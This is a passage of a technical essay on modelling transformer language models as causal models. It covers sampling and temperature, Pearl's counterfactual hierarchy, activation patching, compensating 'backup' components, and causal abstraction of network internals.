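# Transformer Language Models as Causal Models, and the Meaning of Counterfactual Prompts

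## How a language model writes text, and what a causal model is

A large language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and replies with more text. Most well-known ones use a transformer, a kind of neural network that computes, from all the text so far, how likely each possible continuation is. Beckers begins *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* with an example in which someone asks a model for its favourite colour and it replies "Blue". What would the model have replied on that same occasion if the person had asked for its favourite food instead?

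If a model always gave the same reply to the same text, we could find out what it would have said to the food question by asking it now. But most models choose their words partly by chance, so even a second run on the colour question might produce "Green". Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, therefore keep the random values from the original run and change only what they want to ask about. Beckers treats each choice of word as irreducibly random. On that view, there are no stored random values to carry over, and a fresh run on the food question is enough to answer the counterfactual.

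The disagreement has practical consequences. A common way to explain a model's reply is to look for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different reply, and this method depends on what "would have" means. Each camp explains its interpretation by drawing the language model as a causal graph, so readers need a fairly exact understanding of how the model generates text to follow the arguments.

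### Tokens, probabilities and the loop

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, which includes one that marks the end of the text.

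Given the text so far, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. In the textbook's illustration, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real vocabulary is far larger, and most tokens get a probability close to zero.

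The network does not produce these probabilities directly. Its last step gives each token a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Write $\ell_t$ for the logit of token $t$, $s$ for the text so far, $V$ for the vocabulary and $\tau$ for a setting called the temperature:

$$p(t \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t' \in V} \exp(\ell_{t'}/\tau)}$$

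The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature raises the leading token's probability to 0.87, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.51. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches one. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so at that setting programs simply pick the token with the largest logit.

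A separate procedure, the sampler, then picks one token from the distribution. In the simplest case, it uses a random number to choose a token, with each token's chance equal to its probability. Many systems first discard the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to p. Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture show why discarding tokens helps, using the prompt "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most likely token gives "the capital of France". Sampling from the full distribution can give "accordion Tuesday gravel", and top-p sampling at 0.9 gives a remark about the city's architecture.

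Users do not always control these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value that a developer sends. Developers therefore cannot remove the randomness from its output by setting the temperature to zero.

The program then appends the chosen token to the text and starts again. In the notation of Chatzi and colleagues, the text starts as the prompt, $s_0$. At step $i$ the network computes a distribution $d_i$ from $s_{i-1}$, the sampler draws a token $t_i$ from $d_i$, and the new text $s_i$ is $s_{i-1}$ followed by $t_i$. The loop stops when the sampler draws the end token. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its later input. In the textbook's example, after the program appends "all", the network computes a new distribution in which "the"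 has probability 0.77. An early draw thus affects every later distribution, so if the sampler happens to draw "blue", the later text will probably be about different things than if it had drawn "purple".

The prompt here is everything the network receives before it starts to write. It usually includes a system prompt, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as a set of instructions that the software silently puts before the user's text. Two people who type the same question into different chat products may therefore give different prompts.

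The probability of a whole reply follows from the loop by multiplication. For a prompt $x$ and a reply made of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$p(w_1 \cdots w_T \mid x) = p(\text{end} \mid x, w_1 \cdots w_T)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid x, w_1 \cdots w_{t-1})$$

Ravfogel and colleagues state this for a string without a prompt; adding a prompt only puts $x$ after every conditioning bar. The product on the right is the probability that the reply *begins* with these tokens. For "all the" in the example above, it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying by the factor in front, which is the probability that the model then stops, gives the probability that the reply *is exactly* these tokens. The product shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. A reply of a hundred tokens, each with a 90 per cent chance of being chosen, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000 even before the factor for stopping.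 So when a reply is long, running the model again on the same prompt will usually produce a different one.

The only random step in this process is the sampler's draw. The model computes the distribution from the text with a large but deterministic mathematical function.

### Structural causal models

The standard tool for statements about what would have happened is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

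- a set $U$ of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set $V$ of endogenous variables, whose values the model itself determines;
- one function for each endogenous variable;
- a probability distribution $P(U)$ over the exogenous variables.

Each function has the form $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the variable's parents, the endogenous variables that feed directly into it, and $u_i$ stands for the values of any exogenous variables that do. The function is written with an arrow because an equals sign can be read in both directions, while a cause produces its effect and not the reverse. The causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each parent to its child. The graphs considered here contain no loops, so the values of the exogenous variables determine all the others.

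An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to show how this differs from observing that $X$ equals $x$. Let $X$ be the sum of the dice and $Y$ the difference. If we observe that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is 0. Misreporting the sum as 2 whatever the dice show amounts to $do(X = 2)$. This doesn't affect the dice, so the probability that the difference is 0 remains one in six.

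In a language model, the text so far, the next-token distribution and the chosen token are natural candidates for endogenous variables. Typing a different prompt and overwriting "blue" with "purple" in a half-finished reply are both interventions. The randomness in sampling is the natural candidate for $U$. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues use Gumbel noise, random numbers drawn from a Gumbel distribution, for $U$, while Beckers's nondeterministic causal models have no $U$.

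### Three steps to a counterfactual

A counterfactual describes what would or might have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Pearl computes counterfactuals in three steps, named abduction, action and prediction in *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019). Abduction uses what actually happened to infer the noise, or at least narrow it down. Action makes the intervention. Prediction runs the altered model forward with the noise from the first step.

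Suppose a toy language model accepts two prompts and replies "Yes" or "No" depending on the roll of a fair die $U$. If the prompt is "Is blue your favourite colour?" ($X = 0$), the model writes "Yes" when the die shows 5 or 6. If the prompt is "Do you like blue?" ($X = 1$), it writes "Yes" when the die shows 3 or more. The chance of "Yes" is one third for the first prompt and two thirds for the second. Someone enters the first prompt and gets "No". Would the model have written "Yes" if they had entered the second prompt instead?

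1. *Infer the noise.* The reply was "No", so the die showed 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each of these now has probability one quarter.
2. *Intervene.* Set $X = 1$ and leave the die as it fell.
3. *Recompute.* On this prompt a 3 or a 4 gives "Yes" and a 1 or a 2 gives "No". The answer is one half.

With a new throw of the die, the model would answer "Yes" to the milder question with probability two thirds. The counterfactual probability is lower because the observed "No" is evidence of a low throw, which makes "Yes" less likely on either prompt.

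The gap can be much wider. Pearl imagines a player who wins a dollar for correctly guessing a fair coin toss and loses one otherwise. Both guesses win half the time, so repeated games will never show a difference between them. Yet a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost. That conclusion requires the rule that connects guess, coin and prize, as well as the odds. Similarly, the figure of one half in the toy model came from the rule for reading the die, and nobody could have worked it out from the two probabilities of "Yes" alone.

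### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, according to the information they require. The table puts one question about a language model at each.

| Level | Typical expression | A question about a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | $P(y \mid x)$ | In a log of past chats, how often does the reply mention blue when the prompt mentions the sea? |
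| Intervention (doing) | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If somebody adds a mention of the sea to prompts, how often will the reply mention blue? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | This prompt did not mention the sea and the reply was "Green". Would it have been "Blue" if the prompt had mentioned the sea? |

The expression in the last row is the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$.

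The top two rows can have different answers because people who mention the sea also tend to write about beaches and boats, and those words may be the cause of "blue". The levels can differ widely even within one structural causal model, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with an invented clinic. A quarter of its patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly give a drug to patients who show it. Among patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not. Yet the drug lowers survival overall, since only 25 per cent would survive if the clinic gave it to everybody and 40 per cent would if it gave it to nobody. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2 per cent would have lived had they taken it.

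The full causal model lets us calculate the answer to a question at any level. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level are not enough to answer the questions at the levels above if the full model is unknown. The short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the practical reason why experiments are not enough at the top level. After a trial, nobody can see how the patients who received a drug would have fared without it.

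Ravfogel and colleagues argue that running a language model again does not by itself reach the top level, even though being able to rerun the program makes language models look like an exception. They also complain that research on language models often uses Pearl's causal terms loosely, especially "counterfactual". Someone who edits a network and then generates new text learns how the edited network behaves in general, which is an answer at the middle level. Reaching the top level requires working out what a particular sentence would have looked like if the edited network had produced it.

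Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with the reply "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." They replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model finish. An ordinary run goes on to thank the user and ask for the user's own favourite colour. A run that keeps the original state of the sampler continues with "It is the color of lavender", which preserves the structure of the first reply. These texts are only illustrative, but they show that Chatzi and colleagues want a counterfactual reply to match the original except where the change of colour makes a difference. Beckers does not accept that resemblance to the original is part of what "would have" means, and treats it as an extra demand that is useful for some purposes and a hindrance for others. For example, a method that favours similar replies is no use to someone searching for a small change of prompt that would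 have produced a very different reply.

### The model's causes and the model's beliefs

A causal model *of* a language model is different from the causal beliefs that the language model may have learned from its training text. If a language model is asked whether a house would have burned down had nobody struck the match, whether its answer is right depends on how fires start. Chatzi and colleagues point to a fast-growing body of studies that test the ability to answer such questions, typically with multiple-choice questions for which people have written the counterfactual statements. What the program would have written if the prompt had said "candle" instead of "match" is a separate question, and its answer depends on the network and the sampler. Absurd beliefs about fire don't make the causal graph of a language model any less accurate.

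If someone gets the answer "Blue" and then asks the model what it would have said about food, the reply is the output for a new prompt, and it may be a poor guide to what the model outputs when given the food question itself. Beckers cites 2025 work by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, who tested language models on counterfactual explanations of their own answers and found that the models did rather badly.

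The term "causal language model" adds to the confusion. Textbooks, including Jurafsky and Martin's, use it for any model that predicts each token from the ones before it. "Causal" here refers only to this left-to-right order and doesn't imply that anyone has drawn a causal graph of the model.

Beckers disagrees with the others about the causal model of the program. For most systems that people study with Pearl's methods, such as diseases or economies, nobody knows the equations. Here engineers wrote the program, and anyone who has the code and the trained network can trace every step, but three questions remain open. The first is which of the many quantities that the network computes between prompt and reply should count as variables in the graph, and which arrows join them. The second is whether the probability belongs to a hidden noise variable, like the die in the toy model, or to the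 token itself. The third is which rules of counterfactual reasoning hold when somebody supposes that the prompt had been different.

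## The transformer's internal computation as a causal graph

In each iteration of the loop, the network uses the text so far to compute one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call this a forward pass. It involves many intermediate states, and the most literal causal model of a forward pass treats all of them as variables. The program determines the edges. If the code uses one value to compute another, the first is a parent of the second. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) put it in *The Hydra Effect*, "the compute graph is the causal graph".

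### From tokens to logits

The program first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it looks up in a table. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still used as a test case in much of this research, adds a second list that depends only on the token's position. Without this second list, the network would have trouble distinguishing "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

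The resulting vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part carries information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head computes a relevance score for each position it can draw on, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are usually called the transformer's neurons.

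Each part adds its output to the vector at its position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the program rescales the total and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits.

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write these steps out for GPT-2. In slightly simplified notation, let $x_k$ be the token at position $k$, $e(x_k)$ its embedding and $p_k$ the vector for its position. Let $z_k^l$ be the residual stream at position $k$ after layer $l$, $a_k^l$ the attention output, $m_k^l$ the feed-forward output, and $\pi_k$ the logits after the last layer, $L$. Then

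$$
\begin{aligned}
z_k^0 &= e(x_k) + p_k \\
a_k^l &= \mathrm{Attn}^l(z_1^{l-1}, \dots, z_k^{l-1}) \\
m_k^l &= \mathrm{MLP}^l(z_k^{l-1} + a_k^l) \\
z_k^l &= z_k^{l-1} + a_k^l + m_k^l \\
\pi_k &= \mathrm{Norm}(z_k^L)\,W_U
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second line, the inputs to attention stop at position $k$ because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the program sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. "Causal" again refers to left-to-right order, but the mask does delete edges from the causal graph. With $n$ positions, an attention layer could have $n^2$ edges from residual streams to attention outputs, and the mask removes the $n(n-1)/2$ that would run from a later position to an earlier one. Appending a token therefore leaves the states at all earlier positions unchanged, so programs store those states between forward passes. The graph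 of each pass contains the graph of the one before.

The graph's edges depend on the architecture. In the Pythia and Falcon models, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, and the MLP takes only $z_k^{l-1}$ as input, so there is no edge from $a_k^l$ to $m_k^l$.

### Two layers and three tokens

Take a two-layer network and the prompt "The sky is", with one token per word. The structural equations for the logits after "is" are:

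$$
\begin{aligned}
z_1^0 &= e(x_1)+p_1, \quad z_2^0 = e(x_2)+p_2, \quad z_3^0 = e(x_3)+p_3 \\
a_1^1 &= \mathrm{Attn}^1(z_1^0), \quad a_2^1 = \mathrm{Attn}^1(z_1^0, z_2^0), \quad a_3^1 = \mathrm{Attn}^1(z_1^0, z_2^0, z_3^0) \\
m_k^1 &= \mathrm{MLP}^1(z_k^0 + a_k^1), \quad z_k^1 = z_k^0 + a_k^1 + m_k^1 \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3 \\
a_3^2 &= \mathrm{Attn}^2(z_1^1, z_2^1, z_3^1) \\
m_3^2 &= \mathrm{MLP}^2(z_3^1 + a_3^2), \quad z_3^2 = z_3^1 + a_3^2 + m_3^2 \\
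\pi_3 &= \mathrm{Norm}(z_3^2)\,W_U
\end{aligned}
$$

That makes sixteen equations. The network also computes second-layer states for "The" and "sky", but they have no path to $\pi_3$ because there is no third layer to use them.

The word "The" can affect the logits by several routes. Its embedding feeds the first attention layer at the position of "is", as well as $z_1^1$ and $z_2^1$, which the second attention layer uses. No path leads from "is" to any state at the first two positions. Overwriting $z_2^1$ can change only these values in the list: $a_3^2$, $m_3^2$, $z_3^2$ and $\pi_3$.

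### Why this part needs no probabilities

None of the sixteen equations contains a random term. McGrath and colleagues treat the input tokens as the exogenous variables, and the tokens and weights together determine every other value. The only randomness comes from sampling the next token. We need a probability distribution over prompts only if we want to know how often a state occurs across many chats.

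This makes counterfactuals about intermediate states unusually easy to evaluate. There is nothing to infer in Pearl's first step, abduction, because the only exogenous variable is the prompt, and we already have it. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, point out that, unusually, interventions alone are enough to support counterfactual statements about the network because it is deterministic. The question "What would the logits have been on this prompt if that head had output zero?" has one right answer, which we can find by running the network once on the prompt with that head's output set to zero.

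The mechanisms are also fully known, unlike those of a disease or an economy. McGrath and colleagues write that "we know the causal model with complete certainty", down to individual parameters, and we can read every variable and intervene as often as we like. But there are billions of parameters, and hardly any has an obvious meaning. The Stanford AI Lab likewise writes in a blog post that one can go through every operation of a network and still be unable to say whether it is safe to deploy.

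### Swapping an intermediate state

To intervene on an intermediate state, written $do(A = \tilde{a})$, the experimenter overwrites it and lets the rest of the network run. The new value could be a vector of zeros, but the network may never produce one in normal use. A common alternative is the value the same state has on another prompt. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. Variengien and Winsor write the result as $\mathcal{M}(x \mid A \leftarrow A(x'))$, the output on prompt $x$ when $A$ has its value from prompt $x'$.

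The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose we suspect that it adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal in a hidden state called $L_3$, and then adds the third. We run it on 1, 3, 5, which gives 9, and on 4, 5, 6, which gives 15. Then we run 1, 3, 5 again but overwrite $L_3$ with its value from the other run. If $L_3$ holds the subtotal, the network adds 9 and 5 and outputs 14. If $L_3$ instead holds only the third number, the output is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, and if it has no effect, the output stays at 9. One swap is weak evidence, so the test has to succeed over many pairs of inputs.

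If we replaced $z_3^1$ in the transformer's run on "The sky is" with its value from another prompt, $z_1^1$ and $z_2^1$ would stay the same, because the mask prevents later positions from affecting earlier ones. The second layer would then combine the third position's state from the other prompt with the first two positions' states from "The sky is".

Tao and colleagues used this to study how models learn a task from a few examples. They asked Google's Gemma 7B whether one sentence follows from another. One prompt labelled its examples "true" and "false", and the other used "cat" for "true" and "dog" for "false". They chose pairs of prompts where the first gave "true" and the second gave "dog", then replaced the last token's residual stream in the second run with the one from the first. When they did this in layers 1 to 17, the model still mostly wrote "dog". In layers 18 to 20, under nearly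 all the label sets they tried, at least 70 per cent of the answers changed to the one that neither run had given, which here was "cat". From layer 21 on, "true" gradually became the most common answer. This suggests that the middle layers represent the answer in a form that doesn't yet depend on the label words, and that later layers turn it into a word.

Variengien and Winsor found a similar division of labour on a larger scale. They took the last token's state in the middle layers from a prompt that asked for the city in a story, and put it into a prompt with a different story and question. The model then tended to name the city in the second story. They tested 18 models on similar retrieval tasks. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the swap preserved at least 70 per cent of the probability the model normally gave to the correct answer.

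### When other layers make up for the loss

Ablation, which means removing a component to see how much the output suffers, can be a badly misleading measure of that component's importance, as McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For every layer they compared two quantities. The *direct effect* is the change in the leading token's logit when the experimenter alters the layer's output but holds every other component at its original value. The *total effect* is the change when all downstream components are free to respond. They estimated the total effect by replacing a layer's output with its output on other prompts from the dataset, 15 for each test.

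They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. The total effect was also smaller because late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was removed. In the middle layers, where both effects were strongest, they together restored about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the size of the drop to the size of the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance.

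A toy model from the same paper shows why this matters. Let $u$ be the input, let $x = u$, and let the output be $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $f$ is a backup that gives 0 when $x$ equals $u$ and gives $u$ otherwise. If the input is 5, then $x$ supplies the whole output of 5 and the backup supplies nothing. If we set $x$ to 0, the backup supplies 5 and the output is still 5. The total effect of removing $x$ is therefore zero, as it would be for a component with no connection to the output. Ablating the backup alone also changes nothing, so the role of either component shows only when we remove both and the output falls to 0.

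Something close to this happens in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model continue with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the logit margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the three together with those eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that no score computed for each component on the intact network can reliably distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures how much a component's importance grows after the main heads are removed. It identifies the eight backups with an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the best method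 that used only the intact network.

Researchers had suspected that models learn self-repair because of dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random. But self-repair also occurred in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot fully explain it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then removed single heads instead of whole layers and tested the effect on ordinary training text. They found repair in many models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from the rescaling step before the unembedding. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, and dividing by a smaller length enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain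 the rest.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that downstream components compensate for an ablation by reducing their existing opposition to the ablated signal, without any backup switching on. They asked four models whether statements were true and identified one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. They then turned that signal down in steps, past zero to the value it has for the opposite verdict. If backups switched on only once the signal was lost, the downstream response should stay flat and then jump. In 68 of the 81 downstream components they tested, the response followed a sloping line instead. Most of these components were already working against the verdict in the intact model, and their opposition shrank as the signal did.

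The straight line holds only within the range of naturally occurring values, and Ahmad and colleagues chose their components because they had an obvious connection to words for truth and falsehood. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the effect to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. This is probably in part because changing one or two neurons alters the vector's length less than removing a head does. Their account also does not fit well with the description of backups as "dormant", although they too tested the heads in GPT-2 Small that handle the "Mary" task. Of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, seven behaved as brakes.

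The causal graph makes repair somewhat less mysterious. An ablation changes only the ablated component's equation, so the later layers compute the same functions as before on different inputs, and "repair" describes the result. McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an output, the one that produced it or the one that would have compensated if the first had been ablated. They suggest borrowing from the theory of actual causality, which deals with such cases.

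### Choosing the grain

McGrath and colleagues used whole layers as their variables, but thought this was probably too coarse. Gong and colleagues used attention heads, of which GPT-2 Small has 144. Ahmad and colleagues used neurons and directions, which are fixed combinations of neurons. All of these graphs can accurately describe the same forward pass. A coarse graph combines several equations into one, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if we changed only some of them.

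For some questions, the graph's level of detail doesn't matter. Every exact graph of a network gives the same logits for the same prompt, even a graph with nothing between the tokens and the logits. We can therefore ignore the intermediate states if we only want to know what distribution the model would have produced for a different prompt, but we need them to explain why the output changed.

People who ask why usually want an answer with far fewer variables than the network has heads, such as "it adds the first two numbers and then the third". The theory of causal abstraction says when such a summary is correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

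$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the detailed, low-level model and $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple, high-level one. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the simple model's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result with $\tau$. On the right, we first translate the intervention with $\omega$, then carry it out in the simple model. The two results must agree for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In the addition example, we get the left side by overwriting $L_3$ and reading the network's output, and the right side by setting the subtotal to 9 in the simple model, which gives 14.

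One high-level variable may summarise several low-level ones. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network in which two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. The two values are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they can represent the yes-or-no variable "the first two inputs are the same". Trained networks tend to spread such a variable over many neurons that also do other things. An earlier team led by Geiger searched a trained network for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm of this kind and found none. The team succeeded after rotating the space of neuron values, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting the mixtures until swapping their values between inputs produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

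### Does every algorithm fit?

If a mapping from network to algorithm can mix neurons, it is not obvious how complicated the mapping should be allowed to get. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible mapping is allowed, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different internal states, that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. If an internal state identifies the whole input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can work out the input from the state and calculate whatever variable the algorithm calls for. After a swap, it can pick a state that leads to the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that we meant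 to attribute to the network.

The experiments are harder to dismiss than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John and trained flexible, nonlinear mappings on Pythia models. They scored each mapping by the share of swaps that gave the output the algorithm predicted. The mappings reached 100 per cent on untrained networks with random weights. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters started to get the task right only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. So we can learn very little about how a network works from a flexible mapping's high score.

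Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They connect it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They grant that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because we can use the mapping to control the network. But they deny that every such mapping explains anything. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the mapping. The critics' own data give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names absent from its training data, it failed. But their mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the test has to be demanding.

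The other obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations or other linear maps. Linear mappings followed the Pythia model's real ability much more closely. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled reason to assume that networks store everything linearly, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can go wrong too. It starts with a thought experiment about a model that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The model also has a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. A researcher could still define a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls singular and plural. Swapping values along that halfway direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can change the verb from "is" to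 "are", as if the model chose verb forms by gender.

They then found the same problem in real models. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and it plausibly stores somewhere whether to carry a one. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to succeed. Swapping out the carry should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and at the best layer such swaps mostly worked. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent. They concede that this is not proof, since other components might have compensated, as in the Hydra effect. The geometry provides stronger evidence, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could line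 up for a genuine grammatical feature that they examined in the same way.

### How much the evidence settles

We can read a network's weights and equations directly, so its detailed causal graph is identifiable, but simpler summaries of that graph raise a problem of identifiability. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and others that the same network can support several causal explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, notes that even when we settle on one simple model, there may be more than one way to map the network onto it.

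Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out how far we can redescribe a network's states without disturbing a causal abstraction. They prove that if each concept has its own block of variables, we can recode the values inside a block in any reversible way, and move the variables around, as long as we keep track of which ones belong to which concept. Any recoding that mixes blocks breaks at least one possible abstraction. For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each be 0 or 1, and replace $X_1$ with $Y_1$, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. No information is lost, but setting $X_1$ to 0 now means setting $Y_1$ to the value of $X_2$ rather than to a constant. Zaghw and colleagues conclude that we should intervene on whole blocks and attach no meaning to the individual numbers inside them.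 However, they assume the blocks are already known, which leaves open how to find them in a language model, and they tested the idea only on small artificial networks.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that identifiability theory could at least show whether different methods find equivalent features in a network. The full title of *Position* (2026) states a more immediate requirement: researchers who make causal claims about a network's mechanisms must disclose their identifying assumptions. For a causal abstraction, these would include the class of mappings the researchers allowed, since the same swaps can support very different algorithms depending on that choice.

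## Where the randomness enters the causal model

The graph of a forward pass ends with the logits, and the text so far determines every value in it. A whole reply takes many forward passes, and the sampler picks a token after each one. To ask what a model would have replied to a different prompt, we need a graph that includes those choices.

### The graph of a whole reply

Chatzi and colleagues write the loop as a structural causal model. Let $S_q$ be the prompt, $\bot$ the end token, and $K$ the largest number of tokens the model may write. Then $S_0 = S_q$, and each step $i$ up to $K$ has three equations:

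$$
\begin{aligned}
D_i &= f_D(S_{i-1}) \\
T_i &= f_T(D_i, U_i) \\
S_i &= S_{i-1} \circ T_i
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $f_D$ is the entire network, including all the attention and MLP equations. It turns the text so far into the next-token distribution $D_i$. The function $f_T$ is the sampler, which takes the distribution and a noise value $U_i$ and returns the token $T_i$. The circle means "followed by". Once the text ends in $\bot$, a special rule replaces the first two equations and makes every further token empty.

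The graph therefore has arrows from $S_{i-1}$ to $D_i$, from $D_i$ and $U_i$ to $T_i$, and from $S_{i-1}$ and $T_i$ to $S_i$. Suppose the reply begins "My favorite color is blue", with one token per word. Replacing "blue" with "purple" is an intervention on $S_5$. It can change $D_6$ and everything after it, but it leaves the first four tokens unchanged. Changing the prompt is an intervention on $S_0$, so it can change every distribution. Neither intervention affects the noise values, because nothing in the graph causes them.

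Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, uses a smaller graph that leaves out $D_i$ and $S_i$ and makes each token a function of all the earlier tokens and one random number between 0 and 1. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses a larger graph for agents, which act on an outside system before they answer. The prompt leads to an action, the environment returns feedback, and a report generator writes a report from the prompt, action and feedback. The action, the feedback and the report each have their own noise. To work out what the report would have been after a different prompt, one has to decide how to treat the environment's noise as well as the sampler's.

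### Why the prompt needs no distribution

The prompt is a root of the graph, which means that no arrows lead into it. Chatzi and colleagues give it a probability distribution to complete the formal definition, but counterfactuals about a change of prompt don't depend on that distribution. Suppose the prompt $x$ led to the reply $y$. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the noise had the value $u$ is

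$$P(u \mid x, y) = \frac{P(x)\,P(u)\,P(y \mid x, u)}{P(x)\,P(y \mid x)} = \frac{P(u)\,P(y \mid x, u)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

The probability of the original prompt cancels. We then set the prompt to its new value, so it also doesn't matter how often people type the new prompt, or whether anyone ever has. Beckers leaves the distribution over prompts out of the model.

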